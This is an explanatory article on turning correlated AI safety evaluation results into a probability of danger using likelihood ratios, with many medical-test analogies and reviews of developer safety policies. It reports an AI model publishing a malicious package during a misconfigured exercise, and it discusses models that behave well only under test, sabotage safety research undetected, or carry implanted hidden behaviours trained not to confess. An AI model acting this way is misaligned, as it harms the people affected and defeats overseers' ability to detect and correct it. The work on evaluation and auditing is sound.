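# Combining likelihood ratios from several correlated indicators of AI danger

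## From one evaluation result to a probability of danger

Developers test advanced AI systems before release, and some government bodies test them too. These tests, or evaluations, measure what a system can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. A system often passes some evaluations and fails others, and someone then has to estimate the probability that it is dangerous. Here, a system is dangerous if it has the capability, the propensity and the opportunity to cause a specified serious harm.

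The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which AI companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, also describes the risk in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This conclusion is based on an alignment audit, monitoring of training data, pilot use inside the company, tests of the model's ability to act covertly, and experience with earlier models. A reader who trusts the audit less than Anthropic does cannot work out how much to revise the conclusion.

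Probability theory can turn an evaluation result into a probability of danger, but the calculation needs numbers that nobody knows well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes this approach for cyberattacks, using a Bayesian network (a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities). The paper treats evaluations as partial evidence and uses them to set some of the network's numbers.

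### A single result

The vocabulary comes from medical diagnosis. A positive result points towards danger, so a system that "fails" a safety evaluation has produced a positive result. A clean result shows no sign of danger. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the hypothesis being tested is true, and specificity is the probability of a clean result if it is false. *Sensitivity, specificity and other statistics* (OSCTR, 2020), a handout on medical tests, denotes these p(T+|D+) and p(T−|D−), where the vertical bar means "given".

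The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A test with two possible outcomes has two likelihood ratios:

$$LR_{+} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Suppose an evaluation has sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is then 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, meaning a dangerous system is eight times as likely as a harmless one to test positive. The ratio for a negative result is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22.

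Neither ratio is a probability of danger. For that one also needs a prior, the probability of danger before the result came in. Bayes' rule joins the two, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write D for danger and r for the result. Bayes' theorem gives P(D|r) = P(r|D)P(D)/P(r), and the same expression holds for "not D". Dividing one by the other cancels P(r):

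$$\frac{P(D\mid r)}{P(\text{not }D\mid r)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)} \times \frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, the prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. A positive result, with a likelihood ratio of 8, raises the odds to 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or 29.6%. A clean result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.22, lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

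Counting systems gives the same answer. If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, the evaluation flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 40 of the 135 flagged systems are dangerous. Of the 865 systems with clean results, 855 are harmless and 10 are dangerous.

Many people expect a figure closer to 80% or 90% because they mistake the test's accuracy for the probability of the hypothesis. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates this mistake with a detector of AI-written essays that has 95% sensitivity and specificity. If an AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays (1%), the detector flags 95 of them and also 495 essays by people, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. If an AI wrote half the essays, about 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. The likelihood ratio is 19 in both cases, and only the prior differs. OSCTR repeats a rule of thumb that, when a test is highly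 specific, "a positive test is likely to be a true positive", but at a prior of 1% this rule fails even for a specificity of 95%.

The prior therefore needs as much defence as the test does. Anthropic's update defends its prior in a section on background expectations. The section covers how people use the model, how earlier models behaved and how training might have produced a misaligned one, but it does not quantify these expectations.

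Few AI evaluations give a simple yes or no. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a model goes through 16 scenarios 20 times each and a second model grades its conduct. The evaluators report the share of valid runs in which the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. That share describes one model's behaviour in constructed scenarios. It is neither the audit's sensitivity nor a probability of danger, and according to the report, the audits do not establish what the model would do in deployment. Turning the share into a positive or clean result requires choosing a cut-off, which discards information.

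A likelihood ratio can vary greatly with the size of a test result. UNMC's *Using likelihood ratios to analyze a series of tests*, a teaching page, gives separate ratios for different degrees of change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. The ratio is 4.2 for a change between 1 and 2 millimetres and 39 for one of 2.5 millimetres or more. An AI evaluation could likewise have a ratio for each band of scores, if anyone had the data to estimate them.

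### More than one result

Bayes' rule applies to a pair of results just as it does to one, with the likelihood ratio of the pair in place of the single ratio. The pair's ratio always splits into two factors:

$$LR(r_1, r_2) = LR(r_1) \times LR(r_2 \mid r_1)$$

The second factor is the likelihood ratio of the second result among systems that have already produced the first. Estimating it requires data on systems that went through both tests. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of tests, because two yes-or-no tests have four combinations of results, three have eight and four have sixteen. Newman and Kohn (2018) point out in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* that even large medical samples may contain too few cases of the rarer combinations.

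The difficulty disappears if the two results are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result gives no information about the other. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate this with a woman named Carol and her dog. Carol is at home 60% of the time after six in the evening and 20% of the time before six. Her dog barks 10% of the time when she is at home and 60% of the time when she is away. Someone who does not know where Carol is should therefore expect barking 50% of the time before six and 30% of the time after. But the hour affects the barking only through whether Carol is at home. Once we know that she is at home, the chance of barking is 10% at any hour.

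The hour and the dog's silence therefore count as separate pieces of evidence about Carol. If we weight the two halves of the day equally, the prior probability that she is at home is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. "It is after six" and "the dog is quiet" both happen to have a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 77%.

Two evaluations of the same danger can be correlated only because both detect it. Suppose we add a second evaluation to the one above, with equal accuracy and errors independent of the first's. The second evaluation gives a positive result for 13.5% of all systems, but for 30.7% of those that tested positive on the first. This correlation arises because systems that test positive once are more often dangerous, and dangerous systems tend to test positive again. Whatever the first result, the second evaluation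 flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. So a correlation between two evaluations across a range of models is not by itself a reason to refuse to multiply their likelihood ratios. Multiplying them becomes a problem when the correlation persists within the dangerous group or within the harmless one.

Multiplication is safe, then, when two equations hold:

$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid D) = P(r_1 \mid D)\,P(r_2 \mid D)$$
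$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid \text{not }D) = P(r_1 \mid \text{not }D)\,P(r_2 \mid \text{not }D)$$

The likelihood ratios of two tests can be multiplied only if a false clean result on one does not make a false clean result on the other more likely, and the same holds for false positives. Newman and Kohn give an example where this condition fails. In nursing-home residents with fever and cough, a bluish skin tint has a likelihood ratio of 5 for pneumonia, and a low blood-oxygen reading has a ratio of 6. The combined ratio for a patient with both is not 30, because both are signs of the same shortage of oxygen. Newman and Kohn think that medical tests are probably not independent in most cases.

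Teaching material does not always mention that multiplying likelihood ratios requires the tests to be conditionally independent. UNMC takes a patient with a 20% prior probability of coronary artery disease and multiplies the exercise-test ratio of 4.2 by a heart-scan ratio of 11.8. The combined ratio of 49.56 raises the probability of disease to 92.5%. The page does not address whether the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients, although both look for signs of poor blood supply to the heart. Ignoring dependence can cause a large error in either direction.

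Anthropic's update describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", which could mean that they come from separate methods or separate teams. The two equations require a stricter kind of independence, in which, among misaligned models, the training monitors are equally likely to miss the misalignment whether or not the audit misses it.

Where the condition does hold, logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

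$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log LR_1 + \log LR_2 + \dots$$

In base-2 log-odds, each unit is one doubling of the odds. A prior of 5% is −4.25. A positive result on the example evaluation adds 3, and a clean result subtracts 2.17. If a system gets one positive and one clean result on two such evaluations with conditionally independent errors, its log-odds are −3.42, or a probability of 8.6%. The probability rises from 5% because a positive result on this evaluation shifts the log-odds more than a clean one does.

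### Where the rates could come from

A hospital can measure a new test's sensitivity by comparing it with a definitive test on hundreds of patients. Nobody has hundreds of AI systems already known to be dangerous, so researchers have to estimate an AI evaluation's sensitivity using substitutes. The usual substitute is a positive control, a system known to have the property being tested for. Researchers measure how often the evaluation detects that property. They can make a positive control by deliberately training a flaw into a model, and they call the result a model organism. The Commission's chapter lists model organisms among its examples of evaluation methods.

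The largest recent exercise of this kind shows how unstable the resulting rates are. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for one country's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They implanted the behaviours by training on either conversations that display the behaviour or documents that describe it, then used two methods of further training to stop the models from confessing. A language model acting as investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess named the behaviour.

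The best set of tools succeeded in 58% of runs. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the models that were easiest to audit (trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession) and 22.2% for the hardest (trained on conversations, with the stronger). Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which recipe best resembles future frontier models. Put into the running example as sensitivities, with specificity kept at 0.9 and the prior at 5%, those averages change the conclusion a good deal:

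| Sensitivity | Danger after a positive result | Danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (assumed) | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.513 (easiest models) | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.222 (hardest models) | 10.5% | 4.4% |

In the last row, a clean result barely changes the prior. The comparison is rough because naming a hidden behaviour is harder than raising an alarm. But all 56 models are narrow modifications of existing ones, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to audit than a model whose flaw emerged diffusely in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that the results of interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organism.

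Specificity is even less well measured. Every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm. Measuring that would require models known to be free of the flaw, and it is hard to see who could certify a frontier model as harmless. False alarms do occur. One AuditBench tool, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, often made models claim misalignment they did not have.

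Earlier systems are a second source of rates, because their behaviour in use eventually shows whether the tests were right. Anthropic relies on this in its update, saying that past models showed no warning signs of dangerous goals after deployment. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a bigger jump in capability than previous releases were.

Tests can also miss danger, as happened with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. In pre-release tests, Anthropic had found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. During a cybersecurity exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the real internet, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The exercise combined mixed signs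 of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution, which no earlier test had done.

Anthropic has since built a replica of the situation, in which Mythos 5 takes a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models do so in roughly 30%. Mythos 5 is now a valuable positive control because nobody planted its flaw. But the 80% can't be used as the test's sensitivity, because it comes from repeated runs of one model on a test designed around that model's known failure. Sensitivity is the rate at which a test detects dangerous systems in general, including those that fail in ways no one has yet seen.

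Some of those systems might behave well because they are under test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for a tendency to sabotage safety research in two Claude models and took their results as initial evidence against it in the newer one. They added that they might not catch a model that had the tendency, since it might act only when highly confident of escaping notice. An evaluation would have zero sensitivity to a dangerous model that always behaved well under test. If its specificity were 0.9, the likelihood ratio of a clean result would be 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, so passing the test would slightly raise the odds of danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

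Even a well-measured rate may not transfer from one population to another. Newman and Kohn report a study of 366 adults that compared a urine dipstick with a laboratory culture. Among patients whose symptoms already suggested an infection, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 42%. Among the other patients, they were 56% and 78%. The likelihood ratio of a negative dipstick was 0.19 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. An AI evaluation calibrated on models with blatant flaws could likewise mislead developers who apply it to models with subtle ones.

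The number of known cases also limits precision. If an evaluation caught four out of five positive controls, its estimated sensitivity would be 0.8, as in the running example, but the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 0.28 to 0.99. With specificity held at 0.9, the likelihood ratio of a clean result could then be anything from 0.8, which is almost no reassurance, to less than 0.01.

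## Combining tests by AND and OR rules

A developer with two evaluations of the same danger often needs a single verdict from them. Under the AND rule, the developer declares danger only if both evaluations are positive. Under the OR rule, one positive result is enough. Medical writers also call these rules "believe the negative" and "believe the positive".

### The order of testing

The AND and OR rules can each be used with parallel or serial testing. In parallel testing, every system gets both evaluations. In serial testing, a system gets the second evaluation only if the first doesn't decide the verdict. A negative first result decides it under the AND rule, and a positive one does under the OR rule.

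Many writers don't distinguish the order of testing (serial or parallel) from the rule for combining the results. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues, 2017), a study of a bowel infection in sheep, uses "serial" to mean the AND rule and "parallel" to mean the OR rule. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) distinguishes the two and shows that the order changes only the number of tests, not the sensitivity or specificity. COVID-19 antibody surveys used the AND rule with parallel tests in Slovenia and serial tests in Norrbotten, Sweden.

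Serial testing can greatly reduce the number of second evaluations. In the running example, the first evaluation flags 135 of the 1,000 systems. A serial AND rule then requires a second evaluation for only those 135, and a serial OR rule for only the other 865.

Serial testing also loses information. A developer who re-evaluates only the flagged systems never learns how the second evaluation would have classified the others, so cannot tell whether both evaluations miss the same dangerous systems. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) warn in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that accuracy estimates from such data are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the selective testing. The two orders of testing give the same result only if people run and grade the second evaluation the same way whatever the first one found.

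### Sensitivity and specificity of the two rules

Suppose first that the evaluations are conditionally independent. The AND rule detects a dangerous system when both evaluations do, and it raises a false alarm when both do. Each probability is therefore a product. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity:

$$Se_{AND} = Se_1 Se_2 \qquad Sp_{AND} = 1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

The OR rule misses a dangerous system only when both evaluations miss it, and it clears a harmless one only when both clear it:

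$$Se_{OR} = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2) \qquad Sp_{OR} = Sp_1 Sp_2$$

For two evaluations with the running example's sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9, the AND rule has sensitivity 0.64 and specificity 0.99. The OR rule has sensitivity 0.96 and specificity 0.81.

Dependence adds one term to each formula. Fanshawe and colleagues credit this approach to P. M. Vacek, who published it in 1985. Let $c_D$ be the covariance of the two results among dangerous systems, which is the probability that both are positive minus the product $Se_1 Se_2$. Each evaluation keeps its own sensitivity, so if "both positive" becomes more likely by $c_D$, each of the two mixed outcomes must become less likely by the same amount, and "both clean" must become more likely by it. The same reasoning holds among harmless systems, with a covariance $c_H$. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic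 test* sets out the resulting joint probabilities:

| Results | Probability if dangerous | Probability if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | $Se_1 Se_2 + c_D$ | $(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2) + c_H$ |
| Only the first positive | $Se_1(1-Se_2) - c_D$ | $(1-Sp_1)Sp_2 - c_H$ |
| Only the second positive | $(1-Se_1)Se_2 - c_D$ | $Sp_1(1-Sp_2) - c_H$ |
| Both clean | $(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2) + c_D$ | $Sp_1 Sp_2 + c_H$ |

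The rules' accuracy follows from the top and bottom rows:

$$Se_{AND} = Se_1 Se_2 + c_D \qquad Sp_{AND} = 1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2) - c_H$$
$$Se_{OR} = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2) - c_D \qquad Sp_{OR} = Sp_1 Sp_2 + c_H$$

A covariance is hard to judge by eye, so it helps to start from a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 under independence and 1 if two equally accurate evaluations always agree. Among dangerous systems:

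$$c_D = \rho\sqrt{Se_1(1-Se_1)\,Se_2(1-Se_2)}$$

The formula for $c_H$ has specificities in place of sensitivities. Fanshawe and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.5 as moderate. In the running example it gives $c_D$ = 0.08 and $c_H$ = 0.045, with these results for the 50 dangerous and 950 harmless systems:

| Rule | Correlation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
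|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 95 |
| AND | 0 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 18 | 10 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.945 | 14 | 52 |
| OR | 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 2 | 181 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.855 | 6 | 138 |

People choose the AND rule to avoid false alarms and the OR rule to avoid missing danger, but the correlation multiplies the AND rule's false alarms by more than five and triples the OR rule's misses. In exchange, the AND rule misses less danger and the OR rule raises fewer false alarms. At a correlation of 1, both rules perform exactly like a single evaluation.

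The two covariances can differ. Evaluations might miss the same dangerous systems but raise false alarms about different harmless ones. The OR rule would then lose sensitivity without gaining specificity. A single correlation measured across all systems can't show this difference.

### A repeated test for bowel cancer

Fanshawe and colleagues compare the independence formula with real data on the faecal immunochemical test, which detects traces of blood in stool. Patients who test positive then have a colonoscopy. The data cover 1,309 adults with symptoms, whose repeat samples a hospital laboratory in Oxford analysed between 2017 and 2020. Ten of the adults had bowel cancer.

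| First test | Second test | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Clean | 1 | 66 |
| Clean | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If a repeat test were equally accurate and independent of the first, the OR rule would raise sensitivity to 0.990 and lower specificity to 0.811. The actual figures were 0.900 and 0.864. The repeat found no further cancers, because the one patient with cancer whom the first test missed tested negative again, and it added 48 false alarms. The correlation between the tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the others.

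The evidence on sensitivity is weak because it comes from only ten cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the OR rule's sensitivity runs from 0.596 to 0.982. Even if the true sensitivity were 0.990, about one in ten groups of this size would include a patient whom both tests missed. The specificity estimate comes from 1,299 patients, and its interval of 0.844 to 0.881 is well above the predicted 0.811. A developer with only five positive controls would have even weaker evidence about whether two evaluations miss the same systems.

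The table also shows that both tests were positive for 63 patients without cancer, so the AND rule would have given 63 false positives. If the errors had been independent and equally common on both tests, the expected number would have been about 13.

Different tests given to the same patients can make some of the same errors, just as one repeated test does. Böttcher and colleagues analysed results from nine rapid antibody tests, which form 36 pairs. Among people who had had COVID-19, both tests in a pair were positive 1.42 times as often, on average, as independence implies. Among people who had not, both were clean 0.99 times as often as independence implies. This second ratio is weak evidence of independence, because it can hardly rise above 1 for tests this specific. Even if two tests with specificity 0.95 always erred on the same people, the ratio would be only 1.05. In the running example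 with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.06, although joint false positives are 5.5 times as common as under independence. Anyone checking evaluations for dependence among harmless systems should therefore count joint false alarms rather than joint clean results.

Tests that look for different signs can still produce correlated false positives. Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 sheep for a bacterial infection, using two antibody tests and a test for the bacterium's DNA in faeces. The best-fitting statistical model allowed the false positives of all three tests to be correlated.

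### Three or more tests

With more tests, a developer can declare danger when at least k of n results are positive. The OR rule is then 1 of n, and the AND rule is n of n. For independent tests that share one sensitivity and one specificity, the binomial formula applies:

$$Se_{k/n} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} Se^{\,j}(1-Se)^{n-j} \qquad Sp_{k/n} = 1-\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-Sp)^{j}Sp^{\,n-j}$$

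The middle columns below show the results for three evaluations like those in the running example. The last two columns show the case where all three evaluations return one shared result, right or wrong, for a random half of the systems and err independently for the other half. Every pair of evaluations then has a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent | Specificity, independent | Sensitivity, half shared | Specificity, half shared |
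|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (AND) | 0.512 | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 0.896 | 0.972 | 0.848 | 0.936 |
| 1 of 3 (OR) | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.896 | 0.815 |

The majority rule improves on a single evaluation in both sensitivity and specificity. The AND rule raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, and the OR rule does the reverse. Sharing halves the majority rule's gains.

These figures depend on how the evaluations share failures as well as on the correlation of each pair. The formula that Mathevon and colleagues use for three positive results has a covariance for each pair and a further term for all three together. Two sets of three evaluations could have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all three fail at once.

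Counting positives also treats every test as equally good. Böttcher and colleagues avoid this by searching every possible yes-or-no rule. There are 16 such rules for two tests, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. They applied the search to three COVID-19 antigen tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens, assuming that the tests' errors were independent. The Siemens test had a median specificity of 100%. One of the best rules was to declare infection if the Siemens test was positive, or if both of the others were. Its sensitivity was 84.6%, with a false-positive rate of 0.003%. A majority rule for the same tests has the same false-positive rate but a sensitivity of only 79.1%, because it misses infections when only the Siemens test is positive.

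### What a yes-or-no rule discards

The best yes-or-no rules all compare the likelihood ratio of the full set of results with a cut-off. For two independent evaluations from the running example, the ratio is 64 if both are positive, 1.78 if only one is and 0.049 if neither is. The OR rule is equivalent to a cut-off between 0.049 and 1.78, and the AND rule to one between 1.78 and 64.

Applying a cut-off to the combined likelihood ratio discards the ratio. At a prior of 5%, the probability of danger is 77% after two positive results and 8.6% after one. Someone told only that the OR rule was positive would put it at 21% in both cases. Someone told only that the AND rule was negative would put it at 1.9%, when the probability is 8.6% if the results were mixed and 0.3% if both were negative. These figures assume independent evaluations, and dependence changes some of them a great deal. Reporting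 the individual results alongside the verdict takes no extra work and lets readers apply a different prior.

A developer still needs a cut-off to decide whether to release the system. The best cut-off depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of error is. With a correlation of 0.5, switching from the AND rule to the OR rule catches eight more dangerous systems and raises about 86 more false alarms. The OR rule is therefore better if missing one dangerous system is worse than about 11 false alarms. The ratio is the same if the tests are independent, with 16 more dangerous systems caught and 171 more false alarms.

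Böttcher and colleagues favour a serial AND rule when a disease is rare, because most errors are then false positives. They aim to use fewer tests and make positive results trustworthy. Fanshawe and colleagues think the OR rule is more suitable for cancer, where a missed case can be fatal. Severe harm from AI is closer to the cancer case, but a developer whose rule raises 138 false alarms for every 44 dangerous systems it catches will be under pressure to ignore it.

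### How AI developers reach a verdict

Most developers' policies compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards against these risks during development.

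Crossing a threshold in any one area triggers these duties, so the policy works as an OR rule across areas of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If each area's evaluations had a specificity of 0.9 and errors were independent across areas, 34% of models that were harmless in all four would set off at least one false alarm. This OR rule does not bring the usual gain in sensitivity, because a test of hacking skill cannot detect a model whose danger lies in biology, so the chance of missing danger in each area depends on that area's own evaluations.

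Google DeepMind's process is closer to screening followed by confirmation. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", meant to alert the company when a model approaches a critical capability level, the minimum capability at which it could play a role in causing severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) describes fuller assessments that build on these evaluations with a wider analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. If the company acts only when the assessment confirms the alert, the two stages form a serial AND rule.

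Using a second test only to confirm positives from the first can miss more cases than using the second test alone. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modelled a rapid COVID-19 test with 70% sensitivity and a laboratory test with 90%, assuming independent errors. Among 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected, the laboratory test alone missed 2,000 infections and gave 1,600 false positives. Using it only to confirm positive rapid tests cut false positives to 48 but raised missed infections to 7,400. In 6,000 of those missed cases, the rapid test was negative, so the person never had the laboratory test.

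The remedy is to make the first stage very sensitive, and setting its alert to go off before a model reaches the critical level should help. Suppose that a lower threshold gave the first evaluation a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, while the second kept its sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. With independent errors, the two stages would miss 12 of the 50 dangerous systems instead of 18. However, false alarms would rise from 10 to 38, and the developer would have to run about 428 follow-up assessments instead of 135.

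OpenAI followed a similar sequence with its model Astra, but it took precautions before it had confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an early assessment found that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company concluded that it did after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. At the time of the early assessment, OpenAI said it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when it began strengthening safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, precautions based on one positive evaluation would miss 10 dangerous systems and burden 95 harmless ones, while a designation that needed two would miss 14 and burden 52. Requiring one positive evaluation for precautions and two for a designation makes sense if precautions are easier to reverse. The details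 may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

An OR rule for releasing a model is also an AND rule for holding it back, since the model is held back only if it fails every test. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is no longer in force, allowed the company to deploy a model either if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place and Anthropic had carried out a follow-up assessment. A model that was both too capable and poorly safeguarded would therefore be released if Anthropic was wrong about either its capabilities or its safeguards. If each assessment caught its problem 80% of the time, independently of the other, 36% of such models would be released.

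Anthropic has since moved towards overall judgment. Its original policy matched each capability level with required safeguards and a commitment to pause if they were not ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on periodic risk reports, with provisions for external review. Judgment had already played a part under the old thresholds. Earlier in February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. A yes-or-no rule records only that the model did not cross the threshold, without the caveat.

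OpenAI's thresholds also lead to a judgment. A group of internal safety leaders can recommend stronger protections, further evaluation or approval for deployment, and OpenAI says its leadership makes the final decision.

The sensitivity of such a judgment cannot be calculated from that of the evaluations behind it. People who weigh each result by how much it should shift the odds could do better than any AND or OR rule, but they could also do worse without noticing. A committee that asks for another evaluation after every positive result but accepts the first clean one is applying an AND rule, whatever its written policy. In the running example with independent errors, its sensitivity would fall from 0.8 to 0.64 after a second round and to 0.51 after a third. A developer could check for this by giving the committee unlabeled results from a mix of positive controls and ordinary models, then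 counting how many of the controls it clears.

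## How far multiplying dependent likelihood ratios misleads

In the running example, two positive results multiply to a likelihood ratio of 64, which is right only if the evaluations are conditionally independent. The exact split of a pair's ratio into two factors extends to any number of results, dependent or not, by the chain rule of probability:

$$LR(r_1,\dots,r_k) = LR(r_1)\times LR(r_2\mid r_1)\times\dots\times LR(r_k\mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

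For two results, the second factor is:

$$LR(r_2\mid r_1)=\frac{P(r_2\mid r_1, D)}{P(r_2\mid r_1, \text{not }D)}$$

The order in which the results enter changes the individual factors but not their product. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* bases its model of several screening tests on this rule.

Suppose the two evaluations have a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous systems and also among harmless ones. Among systems that the first evaluation flags, the second flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 55% of the harmless ones. The second positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.55, or 1.64, compared with 8 on its own. The likelihood ratio for both positive results together is 8 × 1.64 = 13.1.

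The joint probabilities from the discussion of AND and OR rules give the ratio for any other correlation. With a prior of 5%, the results are:

| Correlation in both groups | Ratio, two positives | Danger, two positives | Ratio, two clean | Danger, two clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (multiplication) | 64 | 77% | 0.049 | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 65% | 0.068 | 0.36% |
| 0.25 | 20.9 | 52% | 0.096 | 0.50% |
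| 0.5 | 13.1 | 41% | 0.140 | 0.73% |
| 1 | 8 | 30% | 0.222 | 1.2% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates the danger when a system fails both evaluations and understates it when the system passes both. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimated probability of danger is nearly twice the correct value after two failures and just over a third of it after two passes.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two evaluations nearly halves the combined likelihood ratio for two positives. If each evaluation gives a certain result with probability p, a correlation of ρ multiplies the probability of getting that result twice by 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. This multiplier is 1 + 0.25ρ for true positives, where p is 0.8, and 1 + 9ρ for false positives, where p is 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes joint true positives 2.5% more common and joint false positives 90% more common. The rarer an error is, the more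 a small correlation inflates the chance of making it twice, so multiplying the ratios is least reliable for evaluations that seem most accurate. If the specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same correlation would make joint false positives almost 11 times as common.

One positive and one clean result have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.78 at every correlation below 1, as long as the correlation is the same among dangerous and harmless systems. If the correlation were 0.5 among dangerous systems and 0 among harmless ones, the ratio would be 0.89, and the mixed results would slightly lower the probability of danger.

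### Two signs of Down syndrome

Newman and Kohn report data on two signs of Down syndrome that an ultrasound scan can show at about 13 weeks: a thickened layer under the skin of the neck and a missing nasal bone. In a study of 5,556 fetuses, whose chromosomes doctors then examined, the neck sign had a likelihood ratio of 7.0 and the missing bone one of 27.8. Multiplying these gives 194. But 158 of the 333 affected fetuses and 36 of the 5,223 unaffected ones had both signs, so the real ratio for the two together was 68.8. With a prior of 6%, a fetus with both signs has an 81% chance of being affected, while the multiplied ratio gives 92.5%.

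The counts imply correlations between the two signs of only about 0.16 among affected fetuses and 0.10 among unaffected ones. If the signs were independent, about 12 unaffected fetuses would have had both, but three times as many did. Multiplying the likelihood ratios also exaggerated the reassurance from two normal findings, though by less, giving 0.13 where the counts give 0.17.

Newman and Kohn think some unaffected fetuses develop more slowly than usual and so show both signs. More generally, two tests become dependent within a group when some of its cases are harder to classify than others. Suppose half of all harmless AI systems set off each evaluation 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with independent errors within each half. Each evaluation still has a specificity of 0.9, but the share of harmless systems that set off both rises from 1% to 1.81%, and the likelihood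 ratio for two positives falls from 64 to 35.

"Not dangerous" covers many kinds of system, so indicators that are independent within each kind may not be independent in the group as a whole. Heckerman (2013) distinguished these assumptions when comparing reasoning methods for Pathfinder, an expert system that diagnoses lymph node diseases. One method assumed that findings were independent given each disease. Another made the same assumption and also assumed that findings were independent given the disease's absence.

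### The effective number of tests

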